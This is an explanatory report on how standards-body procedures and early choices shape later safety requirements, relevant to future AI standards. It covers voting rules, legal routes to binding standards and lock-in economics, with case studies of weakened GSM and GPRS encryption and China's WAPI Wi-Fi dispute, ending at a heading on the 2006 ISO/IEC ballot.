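# How contested standards bodies shape later safety requirements for AI

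## How technical standards become binding and why they are hard to change

A technical standard is a published set of agreed specifications for a product, a process or the way an organisation runs its work. Examples include the dimensions of a shipping container and the list of controls auditors use to judge a company's data security. Standards are voluntary in principle, but a statute, a contract or the market can make them binding. The organisations that write them, called standards bodies, range from a United Nations agency to partnerships in which companies hold the votes. Governments mostly left this work to industry until the dispute over 5G mobile networks in the 2010s. Since then, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), Australia, the United States and the European Union have adopted strategies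 that call for standards to reflect their own values and interests, and China also has a national standards strategy.

How long standards last matters especially for artificial intelligence (AI) because many of its safety requirements are still unwritten. A safety requirement is something a system or its developer must do to limit harm, and the term here includes security requirements. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, urged AI laboratories to join standards committees early to establish good ground rules before competition intensified. That advice assumes that the text of early standards lasts. If it does, whoever controls a committee in its first years will influence safety requirements long afterwards. The early contests matter much less than the governments involved believe if later lawmakers and engineers can simply replace that text.

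### Who decides, and by what rule

Four rulebooks govern most of the relevant standards bodies: ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022), the joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026), the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026) and the working procedures of 3GPP (2025). All four put consensus first, but they differ in who has to agree and what happens when agreement fails.

| Body | Who votes | Test when it comes to a count |
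|---|---|---|
| ITU | Member states, in the formal consultation | 70% of replies in favour before a text with policy or regulatory implications can go forward for approval |
| ISO and IEC | One national body per country | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | National bodies | 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the population of all those voting |
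| CENELEC | National bodies | A simple majority, plus 71% of weighted votes |
| 3GPP | Mostly companies | 71% of votes cast |

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. It has 194 member states, according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*, and companies can take part as sector members. Its standards are called Recommendations and can be approved in two ways. Ordinary technical texts go through a procedure without formal consultation of governments. For texts with policy or regulatory implications, the director of ITU's standardisation bureau gives at least three months' notice and asks the member states whether the expert group may consider approval. The group can proceed if 70% of the replies are favourable, or if nobody replies. Both procedures give a Recommendation the same status, but the choice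 between them determines how much say governments get. Votes are rare. When member states voted on the leadership of an expert group at ITU's 2024 standards assembly, the DNS Research Federation called it very unusual. Once a text is approved, members should normally leave it unchanged for at least two years, unless an amendment only adds to the agreement or corrects a significant error.

In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each country acts through a national body. Experts prepare a working draft, national bodies comment on a committee draft, and they then vote on an enquiry draft over 12 weeks. If that vote leads to technical changes, a six-week vote on a final draft usually follows. A draft needs consensus to reach the first ballot. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition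 on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This does not require unanimity, and the committee's leadership judges whether it has been reached. The leadership must hear sustained objectors and try in good faith to satisfy them, but it may proceed if they remain opposed.

A draft can pass one voting test and fail the other. Suppose 30 participating members vote and 20 approve. The approvals meet the two-thirds requirement, but the ten negative votes are a third of the total, above the one-quarter limit. The draft then fails unless at least ten national bodies from outside the committee also approve it. ISO explains that participating members must vote on the enquiry draft, while other full members may. A negative vote without technical reasons does not count.

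Much of this procedure pushes decisions towards the beginning. National bodies have a duty to state their position early in the work rather than save it for the final vote. Expanding a project's scope requires a two-thirds majority. Once the final draft is out, nobody can make technical changes, and any comments wait for the next review. A country that joins late can therefore still vote against the draft, but it has little chance of changing the text.

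Like ISO, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC consist of national bodies, but their decisions bind their members more strongly. Together with the telecommunications institute ETSI, they adopt European standards under the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation. Members must publish each approved European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. From the start of a project, they also agree to a "standstill", promising not to publish national text that would prejudice the European standard. For standards that support EU legislation, the EU has made that promise a legal duty.

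When the European Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for a core group, essentially the bodies of countries in the European single market. If the counts differ and nobody can broker an agreement, the core group decides. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* cites a 2022 EU regulation as the reason. A less prominent rule, which may matter more for early control, requires CEN-CENELEC to establish before drafting anything whether published international work would be acceptable as the European standard. This gives text already agreed at ISO or IEC an advantage in Europe.

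The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks and has no legal personality. Seven regional standards organisations run it: two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. A company joins through one of them and then acts in its own right. Since subsidiaries can hold separate memberships, one corporate group can cast up to 16 votes in a ballot, with no more than eight through any one regional partner. A member that misses three ordinary face-to-face meetings in a row loses its vote. Governments have no special vote, but if a country's regulations require a particular option, 3GPP must include it in the specification, and the technical groups are not supposed to debate it.

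Votes are a poor measure of control because most of the choices in a standard come from the people who submit contributions (technical proposals), edit the drafts and chair the meetings. The United States Studies Centre found that China has become the most active participant in ISO and IEC and has multiplied its leadership positions in technical committees between five and 17 times over a few decades. It attributes most of that rise to China's economic growth and innovation. It also found that European countries are overrepresented relative to their innovation, and it found no capture of either body so far. Leadership counts are evidence of the opportunity to influence standards, but they cannot show that any standard came out differently because of who held the positions.

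### Four routes from voluntary text to obligation

The most direct route runs through law. A legislature can name a standard in a statute, and from then on whoever departs from the standard breaks the law. The EU uses a less direct method for many products, and the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, relies on it too:

1. Legislators write "essential requirements" into an act. These are broad demands, for instance that a machine must not endanger the person who operates it.
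2. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to translate the demands into technical detail.
3. The body drafts and adopts a text under its own rules. A European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law is a harmonised standard.
4. The Commission assesses the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.
5. Authorities must then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

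Manufacturers can choose not to use the standard, but they must then prove by other means that their products meet the essential requirements, and for some products they must also pay an outside assessor. A product that follows the standard is presumed to comply, though an authority can still prove that it is unsafe. In practice most firms follow the standard because it is cheaper, so the committee's text in effect determines what the law requires. The EU's Court of Justice came close to saying so in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), when it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it.

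A standards committee has more power when the law is less exact. A requirement that a pressure vessel withstand a stated load leaves the committee little to decide. If the law requires an "appropriate" level of something, the committee has to make a policy choice about what is appropriate. The recitals to the European Union's 2012 regulation call for precise essential requirements so that standards bodies do not misinterpret them.

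Procurement contracts are a second route, and they can make a standard binding without legislation. A buyer names a standard in its tender, bidders produce a certificate or test report, and the signed contract makes conformity a term that the buyer can enforce. The main contractor then passes the term down to its suppliers. For example, a standard US Department of Defense clause obliges contractors who handle certain defence information to follow a catalogue of cybersecurity controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They must also put the clause into the relevant subcontracts, so the controls can bind even a small machine shop. EU procurement law softens the effect, since a public buyer who names a standard must normally add the words "or equivalent".

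The third route binds governments. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, a state that regulates products must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules where they exist. It can depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. If it follows them, other members must presume that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can prove otherwise.

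These duties are enforceable. The EU once allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", although the international food standard allowed others with a suitable label. Peru, which exported one of the others, complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have used the international standard as a basis for its rule.

The WTO agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. Instead, the committee that oversees it has set out six principles for developing such standards, which ISO/IEC reproduce at the front of their directives: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. A dispute over how a standards committee did its work can therefore become a dispute over whether its standard binds anyone. The agreement gives early drafters real leverage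 over states that choose to regulate, but it does not oblige states to regulate and places no duty on companies.

Market adoption, the fourth route, does not need an authority to impose a standard. A large supplier builds to one, makers of complementary products follow, and soon products that depart from it will not connect or will not sell. Bank cards are a familiar example. Certification can create similar pressure even where products do not need to connect, because customers come to expect the certificate. Cihon credits international standards bodies with spreading cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries.

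The same author also argues that market forces give too little reason to adopt standards for fundamental research and other practices far removed from any sale. A customer can tell whether two devices connect, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI developer took care during training, and much of the harm may fall on people who bought nothing. On this account, safety standards need the backing of law or contracts more than compatibility standards do.

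### The economics of lock-in

Binding standards can persist through what economists call lock-in, when an early choice survives although a better one is available, because changing it costs too much or needs too many parties to move together. The modern debate began with Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which argued that the QWERTY keyboard layout won in the nineteenth century through a series of small historical accidents. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists knew. Retraining typists cost more than altering machines, so machines were built to suit the typists. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, August Dvorak's, repaid its cost within ten days of full-time work, yet QWERTY remained the standard.

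Brian Arthur (1989) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In a simple version of his model, a user values technology A at *a* + *r·n*(A) and technology B at *b* + *r·n*(B), where *n* is the number of people who have already adopted each technology and *r* is the benefit each adopter adds. A user who prefers B for its own sake, so that *b* is larger than *a*, still picks A once A's lead in adopters exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*r*. If users with different tastes arrive in random order, the lead fluctuates at first but eventually crosses the threshold for one technology, and everyone after that chooses the leader. The early arrivals decide which technology wins, and it can be the one that would have served users worse in the long run.

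Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) examines when firms abandon an old standard. If all firms know that they all prefer the new standard, they switch. If each is unsure what the others prefer, all may wait for another to move first, and the old standard survives even though every firm would prefer the new one. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. They later showed that the opposite can happen, when newcomers rush to a new technology and strand the installed base, meaning the equipment, software and users that already depend on the old one. In 1988 they compared committees with markets and found that committees are slower but more likely to reach agreement, an advantage of standards bodies that accounts of capture tend to leave out.

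In a hypothetical example, standard A is worth 6 + 0.1*n* to a user when *n* others use it, and standard B, which is safer, is worth 10 + 0.1*n*. If nobody uses B yet, a newcomer prefers A once more than 40 people use A, because 0.1 × 40 offsets B's advantage of 4.

Suppose all 100 users are on A. Each has 99 fellow users and gets 15.9. Anyone who moves to B alone gets 10, a loss of 5.9. If all 100 move together, each gets 19.9, a gain of 4, so moving together is worthwhile only if switching costs are below 4 per user. Ignoring switching costs, the tipping point comes once 30 users have moved. The next user then gets 13.0 by moving to B and 12.9 by staying on A, so they move, and the rest follow for the same reason. But the first 30 each drop from 15.9 to 12.9, with no guarantee that anyone will follow them.

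Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that such traps are common. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) re-examined the evidence on keyboards and found it weak. The Navy study had serious design flaws, and Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his layout, was probably involved in it. A government test in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining typists. More broadly, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that if B is worth 4 more to each of 100 users, someone can profit by organising the move. The owner of B, for example, can subsidise the first adopters, rent out the equipment or sell an adapter. They also distinguished three cases that are often lumped together as lock-in. Some early choices look poor only in hindsight. Others are known to be inferior, but replacing them would cost more than the replacement is worth, so keeping them is sensible. Lock-in is a failure only in the third case, where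 people could have had a better outcome at an acceptable cost but did not get it.

The critics showed that a standard's persistence proves very little by itself. Anyone who claims harmful lock-in has to identify a better alternative and a price at which people could have adopted it. But the critics did not refute the threshold in Arthur's model, and the mechanism can be real even though QWERTY is a weak example of it.

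The profit argument is weakest on safety, however, because it assumes that the people who gain from the better standard also pay for it. Suppose, in the invented example, that B also spares outsiders harm worth 3 for every user who adopts it, and that switching costs 5. Each switch would benefit society by 7, which is more than it costs, but the user would gain only 4 and so would not switch. No entrepreneur can collect the other 3 from outsiders who do not know that they are at risk. Many formal standards also have no single owner who could profit from subsidising a switch. A government with authority over enough of the users can still solve the problem of the first 30 by setting a date by which everyone must change.

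### Compatibility, law and wording

The economists were mostly thinking of products that must work together. A standard can also persist for reasons unrelated to compatibility, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

The lock-in in the invented example comes from compatibility, because products must keep working with those already in use. Engineers can loosen it with adapters or with equipment that supports both the old and new standards. But supporting both can weaken security, because a device that still accepts a weak old method is vulnerable to an attacker who can force it to use that method.

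Legal lock-in arises when a statute, regulator or contract refers to a standard. If the reference is dated, it points to one edition, which stays in force until someone with legal authority updates the reference, even if the committee has long since published a better one. An undated reference applies the obligation to each new edition, which lets the committee change the law. Equipment may not be an obstacle to changing a legally binding standard, and a rule about paperwork could change overnight if the people with authority approved it.

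Standards also become locked in through copied wording, which is even harder to trace. People drafting later rules copy an early definition, measure or threshold, often because they want to be consistent with existing rules or lack the time to write their own. Management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes rather than how well a product performs, are especially prone to this. ISO and IEC have a harmonised structure for all of them, so new ones inherit it, including ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that develop or use AI. Copied wording is easy to change in one document but hard to change once dozens share it. It can also carry an early committee's idea of what counts as a risk into laws whose drafters never debated it.

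Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a mobile phone cipher and a law on AI developers. What choice was made early? Who controlled it? What did a law, a contract or the market later require? What, if anything, changed the early choice? The last question matters most, because a later requirement can match an early standard simply because the standard was good. The match is evidence of lock-in only where a better option was available and the people who wanted it could not get others to adopt it.

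## Weak encryption in second-generation mobile networks

GSM is the standard behind most second-generation (2G) mobile networks, the first digital ones. A committee of European telephone administrations began work on it in 1982, and ETSI took over in 1989. The first GSM networks opened in 1991, and operators on every continent later adopted the standard. As a result, a few European delegations chose the encryption for phones all over the world. They chose weak encryption, partly on purpose, and some networks still use it.

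GSM encrypts only the radio link between a phone and the network's nearby equipment. The SIM card and the network each compute a temporary session key, which a cipher uses to scramble the call. A key is a string of bits, and every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A key's nominal length can overstate its strength. If the last ten bits of a 64-bit key are always zero, only 2⁵⁴ keys are possible, roughly a thousandth of 2⁶⁴, and the key has an effective length of 54 bits.

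### The dispute over key length

*We Were Pressured to Weaken the Mobile Security in the 80's* (Færaas, 2014), published in the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, reports the accounts of four people involved in the GSM negotiations. Jan Arild Audestad, of the Norwegian operator Telenor, recalled that the project began with a proposal for 128-bit keys, which were expected to stay secure for 15 years. By these accounts, the British asked for 48 bits, the West Germans objected because they wanted protection against East German spying, and the delegations settled on 64 bits with the last ten set to zero. Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK* also mentions a possible commercial motive, since phones with 128-bit encryption could not have been sold in communist Eastern Europe.

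Thomas Haug, a former Ericsson engineer and one of GSM's main architects, said a British delegate had told him that the British secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily. The Local published his account in English in *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014). These are memories from a quarter of a century earlier, and Haug knew of the British motive only second-hand. If Audestad remembered the numbers correctly, the agreed key length was six bits more than the British wanted and 74 bits less than originally proposed.

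Independent evidence supports the ten zeros. *Eavesdropping on GSM* (2011) recounts that in 1998 researchers reverse-engineered COMP128, the algorithm that most operators originally used to compute session keys, and found that it produced 54 bits followed by ten zeros. The zeros came from the key generator, and the cipher accepted all 64 bits. An operator could therefore in principle have restored the missing bits by issuing new SIM cards and updating its own systems, without waiting for anyone else. Many were slow to do so. In November 2009 the operators' trade body, the GSM Association (GSMA), was still working to withdraw the first version of COMP128, according to Osmocom's *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a timeline that an open-source telecoms project compiled largely from 3GPP meeting reports.

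### Weaker ciphers for export

The original GSM cipher, now called A5/1, dates from 1987 and became the main one in most Western countries. A5/2, a stripped-down version for export, had an effective key length of 40 bits, according to the survey *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017). That is 14 bits fewer than the 54 in the European compromise, or about 16,000 times fewer possible keys. By 2004 most GSM operators worldwide were using A5/2, and GSMA's *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004) attributes this to export controls.

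Export controls also influenced the next cipher. In the late 1990s ETSI added a data service called GPRS, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection. Its protocols differed from those for calls, so it needed its own encryption. A task force of six organisations finished the cipher, now known as GEA-1, in early May 1998, on a budget of 429 working days.

ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998) sets out the requirements the task force had to meet. The cipher had to be fit for at least ten years of continuous use, protect data at least about as well as GSM's existing ciphers, and be "generally exportable". The designers were to make it as strong as they could within that export limit. Matching the existing ciphers was undemanding if they included the weak A5/2. ETSI gave the specification only to approved recipients who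 promised confidentiality, so independent cryptographers had no chance to object before the cipher went into phones.

### The 2021 study of GEA-1

Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) gave the first full public analysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2 in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*. They obtained both ciphers from a source who wished to remain anonymous. To make sure the ciphers were genuine, they checked them against published test data and confirmed that their versions worked with commercial phones.

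GEA-1 takes a 64-bit key. Two of the cipher's three internal components should together have close to 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but Beierle and colleagues found that the start-up procedure allows only 2⁴⁰. Breaking the cipher therefore takes about 17 million times less work than the key length implies, and ordinary modern hardware can do it.

To find out whether the weakness could be an accident, the team generated a million random variants of the relevant components. None lost nearly as much strength. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), Christof Beierle said such a coincidence was about as likely as getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row.

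The experiment is good evidence of intent, but it does not show who asked for 40 bits. Beierle and colleagues point to a French decree of 1998 that relaxed controls on cryptography if trying every key took no more than 2⁴⁰ attempts. The 40-bit figure matches, but the exemption covered use and import, not export. The decree also exempted civilian mobile phones without end-to-end encryption from authorisation, whatever their key length. French law alone therefore does not fully explain the 40-bit limit, and the published requirements for GEA-1 do not specify a limit.

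ETSI did not dispute the main finding. According to TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*, a spokesperson told *Vice* that "we followed export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1". Two years later, ETSI (2023) said that export controls also determine the strength of encryption in TETRA, a radio standard for critical communications with dedicated networks in more than 120 countries.

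GEA-2 followed about a year after GEA-1, when governments had eased the export controls. Beierle and colleagues found no sign that it had been deliberately weakened. They could still break it with about 34 times the work GEA-1 required, although an attacker would also need to know far more of the transmitted data in advance. The export rules explain why GEA-1 was so weak, but loosening them was not enough to produce a strong cipher.

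ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. The team later found that all six models it tested, released from 2016 to 2018 with radio chips from five manufacturers, still supported the cipher. The models were the iPhone 8 and XR, Samsung Galaxy S9, Nokia 3.1, Huawei P9 lite and OnePlus 6T.

The practical danger was small by then. Beierle and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 operators in which none gave priority to GEA-1, four preferred GEA-2, 58 preferred the stronger GEA-3, and 38 preferred no GPRS encryption. Most internet traffic now also has its own encryption, separate from the network's. But a phone that supports GEA-1 can still endanger data sent under a stronger cipher, because an attacker who gets the phone to use GEA-1 may recover a key that also protected an earlier session.

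### Changing the text and changing the equipment

The industry had already faced that problem with A5/2. In August 2003 researchers published an efficient attack on the cipher. The attack also affected networks that didn't use A5/2, because GSM computed session keys the same way for every cipher. Breaking A5/2 could therefore reveal a key that also worked for a stronger cipher, which put anyone whose phone still supported A5/2 at risk.

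In May 2004, GSMA asked 3GPP's security group to approve a phase-out of A5/2 by the end of 2005. GSMA expected this to be easy because suppliers already sold network equipment with A5/1, it assumed operators would need only a minor software upgrade, and talks on permission to export A5/1 had succeeded. Yet in July 2006 some manufacturers were still reluctant to remove A5/2 because some operators, mainly in North America, were using it.

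GSM had required phones to support A5/1 from the start, so those operators could have switched without waiting for new handsets. Their delay also affected other operators' customers, because phone makers kept A5/2 in handsets used on networks with stronger encryption. A manufacturer that removed A5/2 would have left its customers with no encryption on networks that had not upgraded. GSMA argued that removing it was preferable, because A5/2 protected calls no better than sending them unencrypted.

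Osmocom's timeline and the work of Beierle and colleagues let readers compare when the standards changed with when the equipment did.

| Change | Text | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A5/2 | GSMA proposed it in May 2004; 3GPP's security group agreed the changes in October 2006 | GSMA reported the removal closed in July 2007 |
| Introduce A5/3 | Specification available in May 2002 | Virtually no support in May 2007; successful live tests by November 2009 |
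| Remove GEA-1 from phones | ETSI ban in 2013 | Still in all six tested phones from 2016–2018; certification tests available in January 2021 |

The security group took 29 months to agree on the text changes for A5/2, longer than the rest of the clean-up took, largely because operators still depended on the cipher. GSMA closed the matter nine months later.

3GPP put the A5/3 cipher forward for approval in 2002 and agreed to publish all its documents, whereas the earlier ciphers had been kept secret. The industry aimed to have A5/3 in handsets and networks by the end of October 2004. In May 2007 GSMA complained that there was still virtually no support for it and warned that nobody had widely deployed a backup in case A5/1 failed. A5/1 failed soon afterwards; *A5/1 is in the Air* (Koch, Nettersheim et al., 2025) dates the first practical attack to around 2010.

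A5/3 was slow to arrive, and the designers had left key generation unchanged. As a result, a phone that supported both A5/3 and A5/1 was open to the kind of downgrade that had made A5/2 dangerous, as *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010) pointed out. In 2009, 3GPP's security group was discussing 128-bit encryption for GSM, the key length that the engineers had first proposed in the 1980s.

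Certification may explain why A5/2 disappeared from phones faster than GEA-1. The mobile industry tests new models before they go on sale, and by July 2007 it had updated those tests to reflect the removal of A5/2. It had no equivalent check for GEA-1 until January 2021, after Beierle and colleagues reported their findings. For eight years, the ban on GEA-1 depended on manufacturers reading and following the specification.

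Even a willing manufacturer may not know what is in its products. Welte's *Structural deficits in Telco security* quotes a maker of baseband chips, which handle a phone's radio connection. The company did not know which version of its software particular phones contained, or whether phone makers passed updates on to their customers.

### Stronger generations with a weak fallback

GSM has a more basic fault. The phone proves its identity to the network, but the network does not prove its identity to the phone, so a rogue base station can pose as a real one. The designers of third-generation (3G) networks fixed this by introducing authentication in both directions. *Architectural Pattern of Health Care System Using GSM Networks* (2013) describes this difference between GSM and 3G. The fourth and fifth generations added further protections.

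Most new phones nevertheless kept 2G as a fallback for places without better coverage, so an attacker can still force them onto it. The user is unlikely to notice, because the network selects the cipher and can send data unencrypted.

Koch and colleagues measured how much A5/1, a cipher from 1987, was still used around Bonn, Germany. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they recorded 565,115 base-station messages assigning ciphers to phones, covering the country's three largest operators at ten locations. On average, A5/1 accounted for about 3% of the messages at one operator, 16% at another and 54% at the third, although all three work in the same country under the same standards. The researchers could not determine whether old phones or the operators' own equipment caused the difference. They counted messages, so a few busy old devices could have raised the figures, and their method could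 not detect unencrypted connections.

### Switching off 2G

The surest way to end the fallback is to close the networks. In the United States, Android Authority's *End of an era* (2026) reported that T-Mobile switched off its 2G network on 3 August 2026. It was the last of the three big carriers to do this, nine years after AT&T. Vietnam set 15 September 2026 for its nationwide switch-off. Its operators had stopped serving 2G-only phones in October 2024 but kept the networks running for nearly two more years because some newer phones still needed them for voice calls. Việt Nam News' *Switching off 2G* (2026) also reports that, by an industry count, operators worldwide had fully closed 158 2G or 3G networks by the end of June 2026 and were closing or planning to close another 155.

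Operators in much of Europe have mostly closed 3G first and kept 2G for industrial devices and old phones, according to research by the consultancy Omdia summarised in BetaNews' *As 2G and 3G networks disappear, regulators are under pressure*. This order makes little sense for security, because 3G has mutual authentication and 2G does not. Omdia's analyst describes the motives for closures as largely economic and technical: operators want to save money and reuse the radio spectrum. Elisa Estonia, for example, ended its 3G service in 2024 and plans to close 2G in 2028, according to Telecompaper's *Elisa Estonia to shut down 2G network in 2028*.

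Operators have delayed closing 2G networks because some people and devices still depend on them. Virgin Media O2 plans to start closing its British 2G network in 2029, and some smart meters still use it. *O2 to begin UK 2G switchoff in 2029* (Hale, 2026) reports that the network carries 0.5% of the company's traffic but uses 10% of the power at its cell sites. In Hungary, where operators plan to close 2G between 2028 and 2030, about 1.3 million devices would stop working. Origo's *Figyelem* (2026) reports that most are push-button phones belonging to older people, and the rest include some alarms, vehicle trackers and cash registers.

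This evidence supports a narrower claim of lock-in than the history of the 1980s might suggest. The committees raised the requirements for later generations, and even for later 2G ciphers, so early control did not determine them. Much of the original weakness came from export laws that no committee could change alone. However, equipment already in use kept the weak options available for decades.

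The use of A5/2 between 2004 and 2007 is the clearest case of harmful lock-in, because a better cipher was available, permitted and, by GSMA's estimate, cheap to adopt. Today's 2G networks are harder to judge. Replacing a million phones or a wall-mounted meter is expensive, and keeping the network open for a few more years may be reasonable for the people who rely on it. But doing so also leaves owners of modern phones, who get little from 2G, exposed to its security weaknesses.

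Those owners can now turn off 2G without waiting for a shutdown, using the Advanced Protection Mode in Android 16, Google's 2025 phone software. Android 17 lets carriers set whether 2G is off by default on their customers' phones, according to Android Authority's *T-Mobile is about to eliminate a major vulnerability from its network* (2026). A carrier can use that setting to protect people with modern phones while keeping 2G running for old meters and handsets.

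## China's WAPI and the contest over Wi-Fi security

Wi-Fi, like GSM, started out with weak encryption. Its engineers developed a better scheme, which was on sale within a few years, but by then China had written its own, called WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure, or WAPI (a WLAN is a wireless local area network). In November 2003 China ordered manufacturers to use WAPI. It suspended the order five months later, and in 2006 the members of ISO and IEC rejected WAPI as an international standard.

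The 802.11 standards behind Wi-Fi come from a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in the United States. ISO and IEC had also adopted 802.11 as international standard 8802-11, and both sides in the WAPI dispute later made use of that adoption.

### Why Wi-Fi needed new security

IEEE meant its first Wi-Fi security scheme, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), to make a radio link about as private as a cable. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, describes two of its weaknesses: the key had only 40 bits, and everybody on a network shared it. To shut out one user, the owner had to change the key on every device.

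WEP had flaws that a longer key would not have fixed. It combined the fixed key with a 24-bit number that changed from packet to packet and was sent unencrypted. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, and if devices pick them at random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 4,800 packets, which a busy network can send within seconds. Two packets with the same number are scrambled in the same way, so an eavesdropper who can guess the contents of one can read the other. In 2001 cryptographers published a more serious attack that worked out the key itself from recorded traffic.

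The repair came in two steps. In 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade body that certifies products, launched Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA). According to IEEE 802 (2009), the committee that oversees the 802.11 group, WPA's encryption method could run on hardware built for WEP, and its designers expected it to serve for about five years while people replaced their equipment. The permanent replacement, 802.11i, followed in June 2004. It uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a public cipher, with 128-bit keys.

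China began work on WAPI in 2001, when its Ministry of Information Industry set up a standards group of 26 members, including Huawei and Lenovo. The group finished a first version by the end of 2002. China published it as a national standard on 12 May 2003, 13 months before IEEE completed 802.11i, but finishing first was not enough to control the standard.

### How the two schemes differed

WAPI and 802.11i both replace WEP's single shared key with separate keys for each connection, but they differ in how a device proves that it may join. Under 802.11i, an office access point passes the login to a server. The organisation chooses the login method, such as passwords or digital certificates, and can often use a login system it already has. Home networks use a shared password instead.

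Under WAPI, the user's device and the access point must each present a certificate. A central server called the Authentication Service Unit checks both, and the device and access point then agree on keys. This guards against a fake access point, a protection that GSM lacked. But WAPI had its own certificate format and did not let organisations reuse their existing login systems, as the IEEE 802.11 Working Group complained in its *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006).

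The bigger dispute was over the cipher. Anyone could download the 802.11 specifications and study AES, but China classified WAPI's cipher as a state secret and released it only to selected Chinese companies. Gao counts 11 of these companies, while Cromer, in *China's WAPI Policy*, counts two dozen. A foreign manufacturer had to reach an agreement with one of them. Many were its competitors, and none was obliged to grant a licence.

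WAPI uses elliptic-curve cryptography to check identities and a shared-key cipher to encrypt traffic. Gao rates it as technically more advanced than its rivals because it uses elliptic curves while AES relies on a shared secret key, but this compares an identity check with a traffic cipher. 802.11i can also use certificates to check identities. Cromer found it unclear which scheme was more secure, and outsiders could not settle the question while WAPI's cipher was secret. GEA-1 is a good reason not to take a secret cipher on trust, because its deliberate weakness escaped public notice for more than 20 years.

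Openness did not guarantee security either. The IEEE group reported in its letter that cryptographers had found no flaws in the design of 802.11i, but in 2017 researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, found a flaw in how devices using the standard agree on keys, though manufacturers could fix it with software updates.

### The mandate of 2003 and its suspension

On 26 November 2003 two Chinese agencies decreed that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless network products that did not comply with WAPI. They gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004. eWeek's *Chinas Wi-Fi Security Stance Ruffling Feathers* (2003) reported that the rule covered every Wi-Fi chip and system imported into China or made there for domestic use.

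China's security argument had some merit. WEP was broken, and Chinese officials accused the Wi-Fi Alliance of taking too long to deal with it. The Chinese standards group also claimed a sovereign right to set rules for the country's security. But by the time the mandate took effect, WPA was already on the market and 802.11i was close to completion.

China also had an industrial motive. Most Chinese electronics makers assembled products around foreign chips, at profit margins as low as 2–3% by Gao's account. Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006) pointed out that a Chinese standard could give them a head start and licensing income from abroad. The licensing rule is hard to explain any other way, since, as Cromer notes, the government could have served the security aim just as well by licensing WAPI to every manufacturer on equal terms.

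Foreign chip makers refused to comply. Broadcom, then the largest maker of WLAN chips, feared having to reveal its designs to competitors. Intel negotiated but, according to a Chinese official whom Gao cites, was asked for more in royalties than it would pay. In April 2004, Intel announced it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. The Wi-Fi Alliance threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China after 1 June. IEEE was more conciliatory and offered to incorporate WAPI into 802.11i, which would have kept a single standard but also kept the work under IEEE's control.

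The US government took up the companies' case. In March 2004 Commerce Secretary Donald Evans, Secretary of State Colin Powell and Trade Representative Robert Zoellick wrote to Beijing that the mandate set a dangerous precedent for using standards as trade barriers. Cromer argues that the mandate broke the WTO rule on using international standards, since ISO had adopted Wi-Fi. But the edition that ISO and IEC had adopted by then still relied on WEP, so China could have invoked the rule's exception for ineffective standards. The licensing restrictions were much easier to challenge because they treated foreign companies worse than Chinese ones. No WTO panel ruled on either point.

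At talks in Washington on 21 April 2004, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI based on comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international work on wireless encryption. According to Gao, the United States promised in return to ease some controls on high-tech exports and support China's bid for "market economy" status in the WTO.

China had another reason to settle. By April only one company, the computer maker Founder, had certified WAPI products. Two ministry officials told Gao that Founder's access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and cost too much to make. If the government had enforced the June deadline, shops would have had almost nothing to sell in place of Wi-Fi, and Chinese laptop makers such as Lenovo would have suffered along with Intel.

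### The ISO/IEC ballot of 2006

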